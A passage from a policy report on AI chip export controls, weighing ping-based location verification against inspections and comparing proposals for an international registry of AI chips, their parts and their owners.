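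The method is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark in the city could rule out China only if the reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds. A chip that needed 4 milliseconds to sign would fail this test even if it were right beside the landmark. This is a practical problem because C4ADS found restricted GPUs reaching China through Vietnam. Officials would have to inspect sites near the border or require chips that sign faster.

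### Hardware that cannot reply

A GPU can reply to a ping only when it has power, the right software and a network connection. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the think tank IAPS, notes that pings therefore reveal little during shipping and warehousing, before the chips are installed. Several of the known diversions happened at this stage, allegedly including the one in the Super Micro case. Pings would have shown only that those servers had not replied, which the buyer could have explained by saying they were still in their boxes.

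Commerce could limit this excuse by setting a date by which every delivered chip must reply for the first time. A buyer that needed longer would have to open its warehouse to an inspector. Some data centers also keep their machines off the internet for security. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says on-site audits would cover those data centers.

A spare module holds a key but cannot use it until someone installs it in a server. A bare die must also be packaged before it can reply to a challenge. HBM stacks have serial numbers stored in a JEDEC register, but anyone who reads the number can copy it, and the stack has no secret key with which to sign a challenge. If a Chinese company removed the memory from a package and put it into an Ascend, landmark servers would receive no reply from it.

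A working GPU could in principle read the serial numbers of its own memory stacks and include them in its signed reply. A later change in those numbers would show that someone had replaced the memory, but not where the old stacks had gone. To trace dies and memory, regulators would still need sales records like those gun dealers keep.

Chips also often fail to reply for innocent reasons. If companies had a million covered chips abroad and 1% were switched off or awaiting repair on any day, 10,000 would fail to reply. Ten extra officials couldn't investigate that many, so they would have to look for patterns, such as 800 GPUs from one delivery that stopped replying in the same week. That would be a much better lead than 800 scattered failures.

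### Pings compared with inspections

The most detailed comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research group at Georgetown University. It considers five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

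They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

Avellar is more willing to use video as a cheap supplement, but warns that a buyer could stage a walkthrough or fake the video with AI. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case fooled people standing in front of them, so a video call probably wouldn't have exposed them either.

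The CSET researchers compared the two remaining methods by simulating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find in more than 10 million scenarios. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

The ranking therefore holds across a wide range of assumptions, but the number of scenarios makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A simulation can vary only the factors its designers included, and nobody has yet tested a large ping system against real smugglers. If smugglers learned to make a chip in China reply as if it were in Malaysia, the ranking could change.

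The result is still plausible because inspection costs grow faster than the cost of a ping system. As calculated earlier, 29 random checks can usually expose a site where a tenth of the servers are dummies, but someone has to travel to every site. If foreign buyers had 1,000 sites and BIS visited each four times a year, ten inspectors would each have to make 400 visits a year. A ping system needs landmark servers and software at the start, but after that, another 1,000 chips add little to the cost.

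The two methods also provide different information. Officials can use pings to decide which warehouses to visit, and inspectors can then open a server and count its GPUs, or ask for the sales papers. Both CSET and Avellar recommend combining the two, with inspectors following up the suspicious cases.

CSET suggests letting companies choose a method at first, so that BIS can see which ones work before it makes any compulsory. It also wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This would address the main weakness in tracing ordinary chips, which is that tracing each resale depends on another company's records. An independent operator certified by BIS would run the servers, because a chip seller that ran them might have to report its own best customers.

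The researchers expect location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, not to end it. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Even a system that missed many of them could be worth its cost if it exposed a few large smuggling rings. However, CSET warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention.

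### Whether the industry can build it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale because chips sit inside devices and servers, often within several layers of infrastructure, and a location means little without that context.

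The point about context is a good one, because a GPU that really is in Singapore may be working for a Chinese company over the internet, and a ping would not reveal this. But the bill does not require continuous tracking, and officials looking for smuggled chips only need to know whether a chip could be in a forbidden country.

There is also evidence that the basic method works. The Heritage Foundation reports a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100, and Transformer reports that NVIDIA says its GPUs can already gather this kind of operating data (telemetry). A demonstration doesn't prove that the system would work on a million chips with uncooperative owners, but it makes the claim that the method is infeasible hard to defend.

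In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is weaker evidence than a public statement or a working product, though it fits the demonstration. It also concerns whether NVIDIA can build the system, which is easier than making it withstand a smuggler who owns the chip.

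### Kill switches and stolen keys

NVIDIA's slogan on chip controls is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. The worry is that any official channel into a chip gives hackers a new target and foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

The June draft of the bill provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that limits where a chip will work, or anything that seriously weakens the chip's cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban, so the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates the clause when it replies that the bill explicitly forbids these features. The clause also covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so the first ping systems would most likely use software or firmware on existing chips.

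A ping also reveals much less than the word "spyware" suggests. The landmark server receives the chip's identity and measures the delay, and does not need access to the data the chip is processing. Critics still have some reason to worry about later additions. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early report on the idea, mentions that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in restricted places if makers added separate mechanisms for that.

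For enforcement, theft of the secret key is the more serious danger. A smuggler who extracted it could put a copy in an ordinary computer in Johor, which would sign every challenge within a few milliseconds while the real GPU worked in China. The signature would be valid and the delay short, so the server would not raise an alarm.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that people with physical access to a GPU may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. But a national system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of GPUs of the same model, at different temperatures and ages, while some owners tried to imitate another chip's fingerprint.

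## Proposals for an international chip registry, and what price and concentrated production change

A chip that proves its identity over the internet helps officials only if they know who is supposed to have it. Most plans for controlling AI hardware internationally therefore include a chip registry, a central record of each AI chip's identity, owner and declared location. The Chip Security Act would let the United States start such a record for its own exports. An international registry would cover every country that joined and track each chip from manufacture to destruction.

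### From the factory to the scrapyard

*OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the routine work of a registry. OHGOOD, short for "Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database", would be a non-profit. Chip makers would send it each chip's identifier at manufacture. This is the easy part, since makers already number their accelerators and can send the list automatically.

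The buyer of a chip would have to confirm the transfer, so that a dishonest owner could not record a sale to an innocent company and keep the chips. The proposal suggests that the seller confirm it too, that the report arrive within about seven days, and that companies name the people who ultimately control them. Resellers would not have to install every chip to prove that they hold it, because that would take too long. The register would therefore be wrong if both the buyer and the seller lied about a resale, which is the stage where many traces of ordinary chips have ended.

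After a chip is installed, the data-center operator adds its location to the register. Many operators rent their chips to other companies, so the registered owner may not be the user. OHGOOD would record large rentals as well as sales.

The proposal has separate processes for registration, transfer, rental and destruction, but none for repair. A registry would need one. If a technician sends a failed module to a workshop, the registry should show that the workshop now holds it. If the workshop moves the GPU package to a new board, someone has to link the package's electronic number to the new board's serial number. Without that link, the repaired module looks like a new, unregistered product, and a smuggler can put the old board's number on something else.

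Owners also have to report chips they lose or destroy. A company could secretly sell 500 modules and claim to have scrapped them. To prevent this, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes verifying the disposal of each obsolete or broken chip, much as governments do with chemical or nuclear materials. According to the OHGOOD proposal, owners who upgrade usually sell their old chips, so a report that a company had destroyed hundreds would be unusual enough to investigate.

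Owners need a reason to keep registry entries correct for years after the purchase. OHGOOD suggests a deposit of perhaps 5% of the chip's price. The maker would pay it at production, and later owners would get it back in five yearly instalments. For a $30,000 accelerator, the deposit would be $1,500 and each refund $300. Officials could contact any owner who left a refund unclaimed. The sums are too small to deter a smuggler who can resell the chip for thousands of dollars more than it cost. An owner who had sold the chip could also keep claiming refunds, unless each claim required new proof of possession, such as a signed reply from the chip.

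### Which layer gets an identity

Shavit (2023) proposed a chip-owner directory as part of a system for checking that countries obey rules on large AI training runs. Other parts of the system would show what known chips had been doing, but they would be useless if a developer could collect thousands of unknown ones. Shavit therefore proposed tracking wafers and dies in transit and making the last recorded holder responsible for any that disappeared. Owners would update the directory when they resold or damaged a chip.

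In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) proposed an international registry in which makers, sellers and resellers report every chip transfer to a ledger that auditors can check. They suggested adding a physical identifier to each chip during production, but said that how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip was an open question. They also considered whether a factory might make unregistered "ghost chips", similar to ghost guns. They thought this unlikely because nobody can make an advanced chip at home, as hobbyists do with pistol frames, but an existing factory could underreport its output. Inspectors could check for this by putting instruments on the factory's machines or comparing its purchases of materials with its reported production.

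That comparison would not be exact, because some dies are always defective. A factory that bought enough wafers for 100,000 dies and reported 80,000 good ones could say that the other 20,000 had failed. Inspectors would have to see the failed dies, or watch the factory destroy them, to rule out a secret sale.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) catalogues methods that governments could combine to verify an agreement, including 37 for locating AI chips. In one, data-center operators register the chips they own and where they are. In another, a chain of custody, firms document every transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain. Of the plans in the table below, the chain of custody comes closest to the Firearms Protocol's treatment of parts. Like the Protocol, it requires documentation for parts without specifying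 whether each die or memory stack needs its own serial number.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would develop in four phases:

1. Member states set up a registry and give each state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier. At first, reports from just six companies could be enough: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
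2. Suppliers document a chain of custody. If a chip goes missing, its latest recorded holder is responsible. Auditors make random visits to factories, sellers and data centers.
3. Members require security features in new chips, which could include location checks.
4. Members stop selling these chips to countries that do not follow agreed safety rules.

Belfield's proposed registry would cover finished chips, and the proposal leaves open whether to include parts. None of the six companies that would report in the first phase makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so that phase would include no reports from the firms that supply it.

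*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also gives the finished chip a cryptographic identifier in its hardware or firmware. The plan's separate register of "components" mostly covers factory supplies, such as lithography machines, specialty gases and the patterned masks used to print dies. It covers HBM only through the equipment for making it. The register would record who had bought a machine for stacking memory, but not a distributor's sale of a finished stack to a middleman.

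*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban the largest AI training runs, has the widest coverage. It would monitor the production of HBM and computing dies, packaging, server assembly, and the destruction of broken chips. For chips in use, it would regulate clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, so a single DGX B200 server, with 1,440 GB, would exceed the limit.

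A cheaper proposal relies on the electronic ID in each chip's die. Naci Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, argues that TSMC almost certainly has a list of the IDs it has burned into its dies. The factory writes each ID by blowing tiny fuses that nobody can restore. A smuggler could corrupt the ID by blowing more fuses, but could not change it to a number of his choice without rebuilding part of the circuit. An inspector can read the ID through test pins on the board without opening the package.

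| Proposal | What gets an identity | Treatment of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Each AI chip | Firms document transfers, but individual numbers are left open |
| Belfield | Each state-of-the-art chip | Left open |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Each finished high-performance chip | Covers equipment and materials for making chips, not finished dies or memory |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Each AI chip | Monitors the making of dies and HBM, packaging and assembly |
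| Cankaya | Each die made by TSMC | Leaves out memory, which other companies make |

A registry would also have to define "chip", which can mean a die, a package or a module. A B200 has two computing dies in one package, so a registry of dies would count it twice and a registry of packages once. If two countries used different definitions, one could report a shipment of 8,000 B200 modules as 16,000 chips and the other as 8,000, and each might suspect the other of hiding something.

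### How the two markets differ

A chip registry has to handle far fewer items than a gun registry. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that the world had about one billion firearms in 2017. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about one for every 50 guns.

| | Guns | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
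| Price | About $500 for an illustrative pistol | About $23,000 in the Hao Global case, or more than $40,000 at retail according to the OHGOOD proposal |
| Number in the world | About 1 billion | About 20 million |
| Makers | More than 1,000 companies, by the Small Arms Survey's count | One dominant foundry and three makers of HBM |
| Useful life | Decades | Usually several years |
| Typical illicit buyer | A criminal or an armed group | A company or institute that cannot get a licence |

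At $500 a gun and $30,000 an accelerator, all the world's guns would be worth about $500 billion and all its accelerators about $600 billion. A chip registry would therefore cover goods of similar total value with about one-fiftieth as many entries as a gun registry would need.

Illicit buyers of guns and chips also want different quantities. A robber needs one pistol, while a company that wants to train a large model needs thousands of accelerators. Belfield therefore expects random audits to catch serious diversion without a check on every chip. Suppose auditors each year chose one in every 1,000 registered chips, or about 20,000 worldwide, and asked the owners to show them. If a company had secretly sold 8,000 chips still registered in its name, the auditors would ask for eight of them on average, with only about a 0.03% chance of asking for none. An audit at the same rate would miss a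 single stolen pistol 99.9% of the time.

The difference in useful life is less clear. Belfield argues that states cannot easily stockpile advanced chips because newer generations soon make them uncompetitive. But the smugglers' warehouse in New Jersey still held A100 baseboards in May 2025, five years after that model went on sale. Old chips may also become more useful as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. If that continued for four years, the same ability would need about one eighty-first as much computation.

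How long a registry should keep its records therefore depends on its purpose. If governments want to keep a rival from competing with the best AI companies, they can ignore a chip once it is badly outdated. If they want to prevent anyone from building a system above a fixed level of danger, a ten-year-old chip could still matter, and the registry would need to keep its record for almost as long as a gun record.

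### Both effects of a high price

If marking an item and creating its first record costs $5, that adds 1% to the price of a $500 pistol but less than 0.02% to the price of a $30,000 accelerator. If the pistol's frame, barrel and slide each need a mark and a record, the cost rises to $15, or 3% of the pistol's price.

Recording every layer of an accelerator would add a smaller percentage to its price than recording a pistol would. The shipment of 1,000 servers described earlier contains 98,000 items down to the memory stacks, so recording them all at $5 each would cost $490,000. The shipment's 8,000 modules are worth $240 million at $30,000 each, so the records would add about 0.2%. The share is larger for parts sold alone. Recording a memory stack that sold for $500 would add 1%, the same as for the pistol, so memory makers would have more reason to object than NVIDIA.

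Because accelerators are expensive, their makers can also afford more secure identifiers. The OHGOOD proposal notes that a separate security chip, which can hold a secret key, costs less than a dollar. But a smuggler could swap a separate chip, so the makers would have to build the same function into the accelerator chip itself.

The high price of accelerators also helps smugglers. If buyers without a licence pay 20% extra, a smuggler earns $100 on a pistol and $6,000 on an accelerator. On 8,000 units, the smuggler earns $800,000 from pistols or $48 million from accelerators. With $48 million, a smuggler can rent warehouses, set up companies in several countries and build dummy servers, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

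A mark good enough for a gun may therefore be too weak for an accelerator. If removing and replacing a number cost $500, nobody would do it to a $500 pistol that they could buy new. The same work would cost less than 2% of the accelerator's price, and a government could afford to spend far more. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat an agreement, and want checks that make violations many times more expensive.

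No chip is likely to resist tampering by a government with unlimited access to it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) suggests a more modest standard, based on nuclear inspections, that tampering should leave evidence an inspector can find. The fuses in a die meet this standard fairly well, because a damaged ID is a warning sign. A smuggler can use a hair dryer to remove a sticker and then replace it, so stickers do not meet the standard.

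On balance, the price argument favours detailed records but makes little difference to simple ones, because recording a number costs very little at almost every layer. Most of the money should go to checking that the number is genuine and that the named owner still has the chip.

### Both effects of concentrated production

Advanced AI chips have fewer manufacturers than guns or nuclear technology. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators use. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Scher and Thiergart report that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. Belfield reports that each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates exports of nuclear technology, has between 6 and 59 makers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three.

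These few firms could number every part when they make it, and they largely do already. If packaging companies also recorded the contents of each package, officials would need to follow only the package. A European dealer who sells a replacement barrel has to report it separately because a barrel can be fitted at home, whereas few people can replace the memory in a B200.

Concentration also lets officials check totals instead of individual parts. For the 8,000 modules in the example, packagers should have received 16,000 computing dies and 64,000 memory stacks, plus spares for those that failed. If the memory makers reported sending the packagers 70,000 stacks but the packagers could account for only 66,000, officials would know that 4,000 were missing without looking up serial numbers. They would need serial numbers only to check whether a loose stack found later was one of the 4,000.

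Totals do not reveal a buyer who is secretly acting for someone else, as Sophgo allegedly was, because TSMC's records would still have balanced. The foundry rule therefore depends on who designed the chip and what it will become.

The advantage of having few makers also depends on those makers joining the registry. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that cutting a country off from AI chips strengthens its incentive to build a separate supply chain. Huawei and SMIC are already building one in China. If China stays outside the registry, the registry will not include Huawei's and SMIC's chips.

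Measured in computing power, that gap is still small, because Huawei lacks HBM. But Huawei sells hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year, so the gap would look larger in a register that counted chips. The gap would also weaken the registry's deterrent. The OHGOOD proposal would deny advanced chips worldwide to companies that repeatedly broke the rules, but a company that could buy good Chinese accelerators instead would lose less.

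Forecasts of how long chip production will stay concentrated have become less confident. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the concentration seemed unlikely to change for the foreseeable future. In 2026, Ansari wrote that the period in which governments could use this concentration was narrowing. Some of the proposed security features, such as a tamper-proof meter that counts a chip's calculations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Chinese factories may be much more capable by the end of those five and a half to eight years.

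A basic registry could begin without waiting for those features, using the serial numbers that accelerators already have. Each year of delay adds to the number of chips that officials will later have to find. Ansari rates a basic registry as a near-term option that needs engineering but no fundamental research, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year.

### Trade secrets and privacy

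Companies have good reasons to keep details of their hardware private. A list of a company's chips and data centers would reveal how quickly it was expanding and perhaps when it planned to train its next model. *AI Model Registries* (2024) predicts that AI developers will be especially resistant to sharing such information. Sastry and colleagues add that a regulator with everyone's data would attract spies, and that an employee who left the regulator for a competitor could take valuable knowledge with them.

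This objection has succeeded before. According to Belfield, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared exposing its trade secrets. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest data centers and to randomly chosen chips or racks, so that inspectors learn as little as possible about the rest.

Cankaya proposes a way to protect the records from tampering without publishing them. TSMC would run its list of chip IDs through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash, and publish only the hash. Nobody could work out from it what the IDs were, or even how many there were. But if a bribed employee later deleted the IDs of 480 dies, the list would produce a different hash, and an inspector with access to the list would notice the mismatch.

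The method proves only that nobody has changed the list since publication. As Cankaya acknowledges, it does not show that the list was complete or where any chip went. It would still cost almost nothing, and a hash published before a dispute would be more convincing than records TSMC produced afterwards.

The OHGOOD proposal, by contrast, would make the whole register public by default. It compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishing the locations of nuclear reactors. The comparison is weak, because everyone can see a reactor and its owner rarely changes, while a public chip register would show competitors each large purchase within days. The proposal also lists narrower options, such as giving each government access only to entries for its own territory. That would protect secrets better but make it harder to trace chips across borders, the main purpose of an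 international registry.

Individual privacy is easier to protect in a chip registry than in a gun registry. Sastry and colleagues ask how an oppressive government might misuse a chip registry and whether small owners could be exempt. They estimate that in 2022 data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A chip registry could therefore leave out almost every computer that people own, while a gun registry consists largely of information about private citizens.

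Any exemption for small owners creates a loophole, however. If owners of up to 16 H100s did not have to register, a smuggler could divide 8,000 of them among 500 front companies. OHGOOD would keep the retailer's order number for each exempt sale, so officials could investigate if the chip later turned up in a large data center. *The Closing Window* (2026) would go further and limit direct purchases by small buyers, who could rent computing power over the internet instead. This would make tracking easier, but universities and small companies would depend on a few cloud providers, and the chips they rented would still be in the register under the provider's name.

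### Chips that are already in use

A registry started today would be missing about 20 million existing chips. Many would be easy to add. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

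It is also easier to know who owns the chips than where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers accounted for only 15% of the chips, although it was not meant to cover small sites. Satellites can reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Someone with 100,000 unregistered H100s could therefore spread them over 11 sites, each slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably.

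*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. It therefore rejects the argument that missing chips will matter less because new chips will soon outnumber old ones. If 500,000 unknown chips are enough to train a dangerous system, making another 50 million registered ones does not remove the risk. The argument is stronger for export controls, since a rival with only old chips falls further behind as others buy new ones.

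*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives a further reason to start a registry even if it is incomplete. A developer who hides a training run by splitting it among many small sites loses efficiency and needs more chips in total. If most chips are registered, the developer will have difficulty finding enough unregistered ones without large-scale smuggling or a secret factory. The argument is weaker while millions of older chips remain unregistered.

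### Trust between states

The United States and China would each have reasons to lie to an international registry. According to the draft treaty, if both merely declared their chips, each would assume the other was hiding some. The treaty would therefore have governments search for existing chips and send inspectors instead of relying on voluntary declarations.

Cankaya's published hash could settle part of the argument. If TSMC had committed to its list before the negotiations began, neither government could later shorten it without leaving evidence. Both governments could compare the number of chips TSMC made with the number owners declared. But the list would not cover chips from SMIC, so China would have to accept a similar arrangement for its own factories.

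Belfield thinks an agreement among American allies is more likely at first, because the United States and China are hostile to each other, China is angry about export controls and the United States fears espionage. Belfield's scheme would at least let China regain access to advanced chips by following the rules, which a simple export ban does not. Other countries might also object. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long called it unfair to divide the world into states that may have a technology and states that may not, and large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could say the same about this agreement.

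Taiwan cannot join a treaty open only to UN members, but it accepts IAEA inspections of its nuclear facilities through an agreement with the agency and the United States. The draft treaty suggests a similar arrangement for TSMC's factories. With Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, a registry could cover nearly every advanced accelerator sold outside China. But without China's consent, it could not inspect the Chinese data centers where many smuggled accelerators end up.
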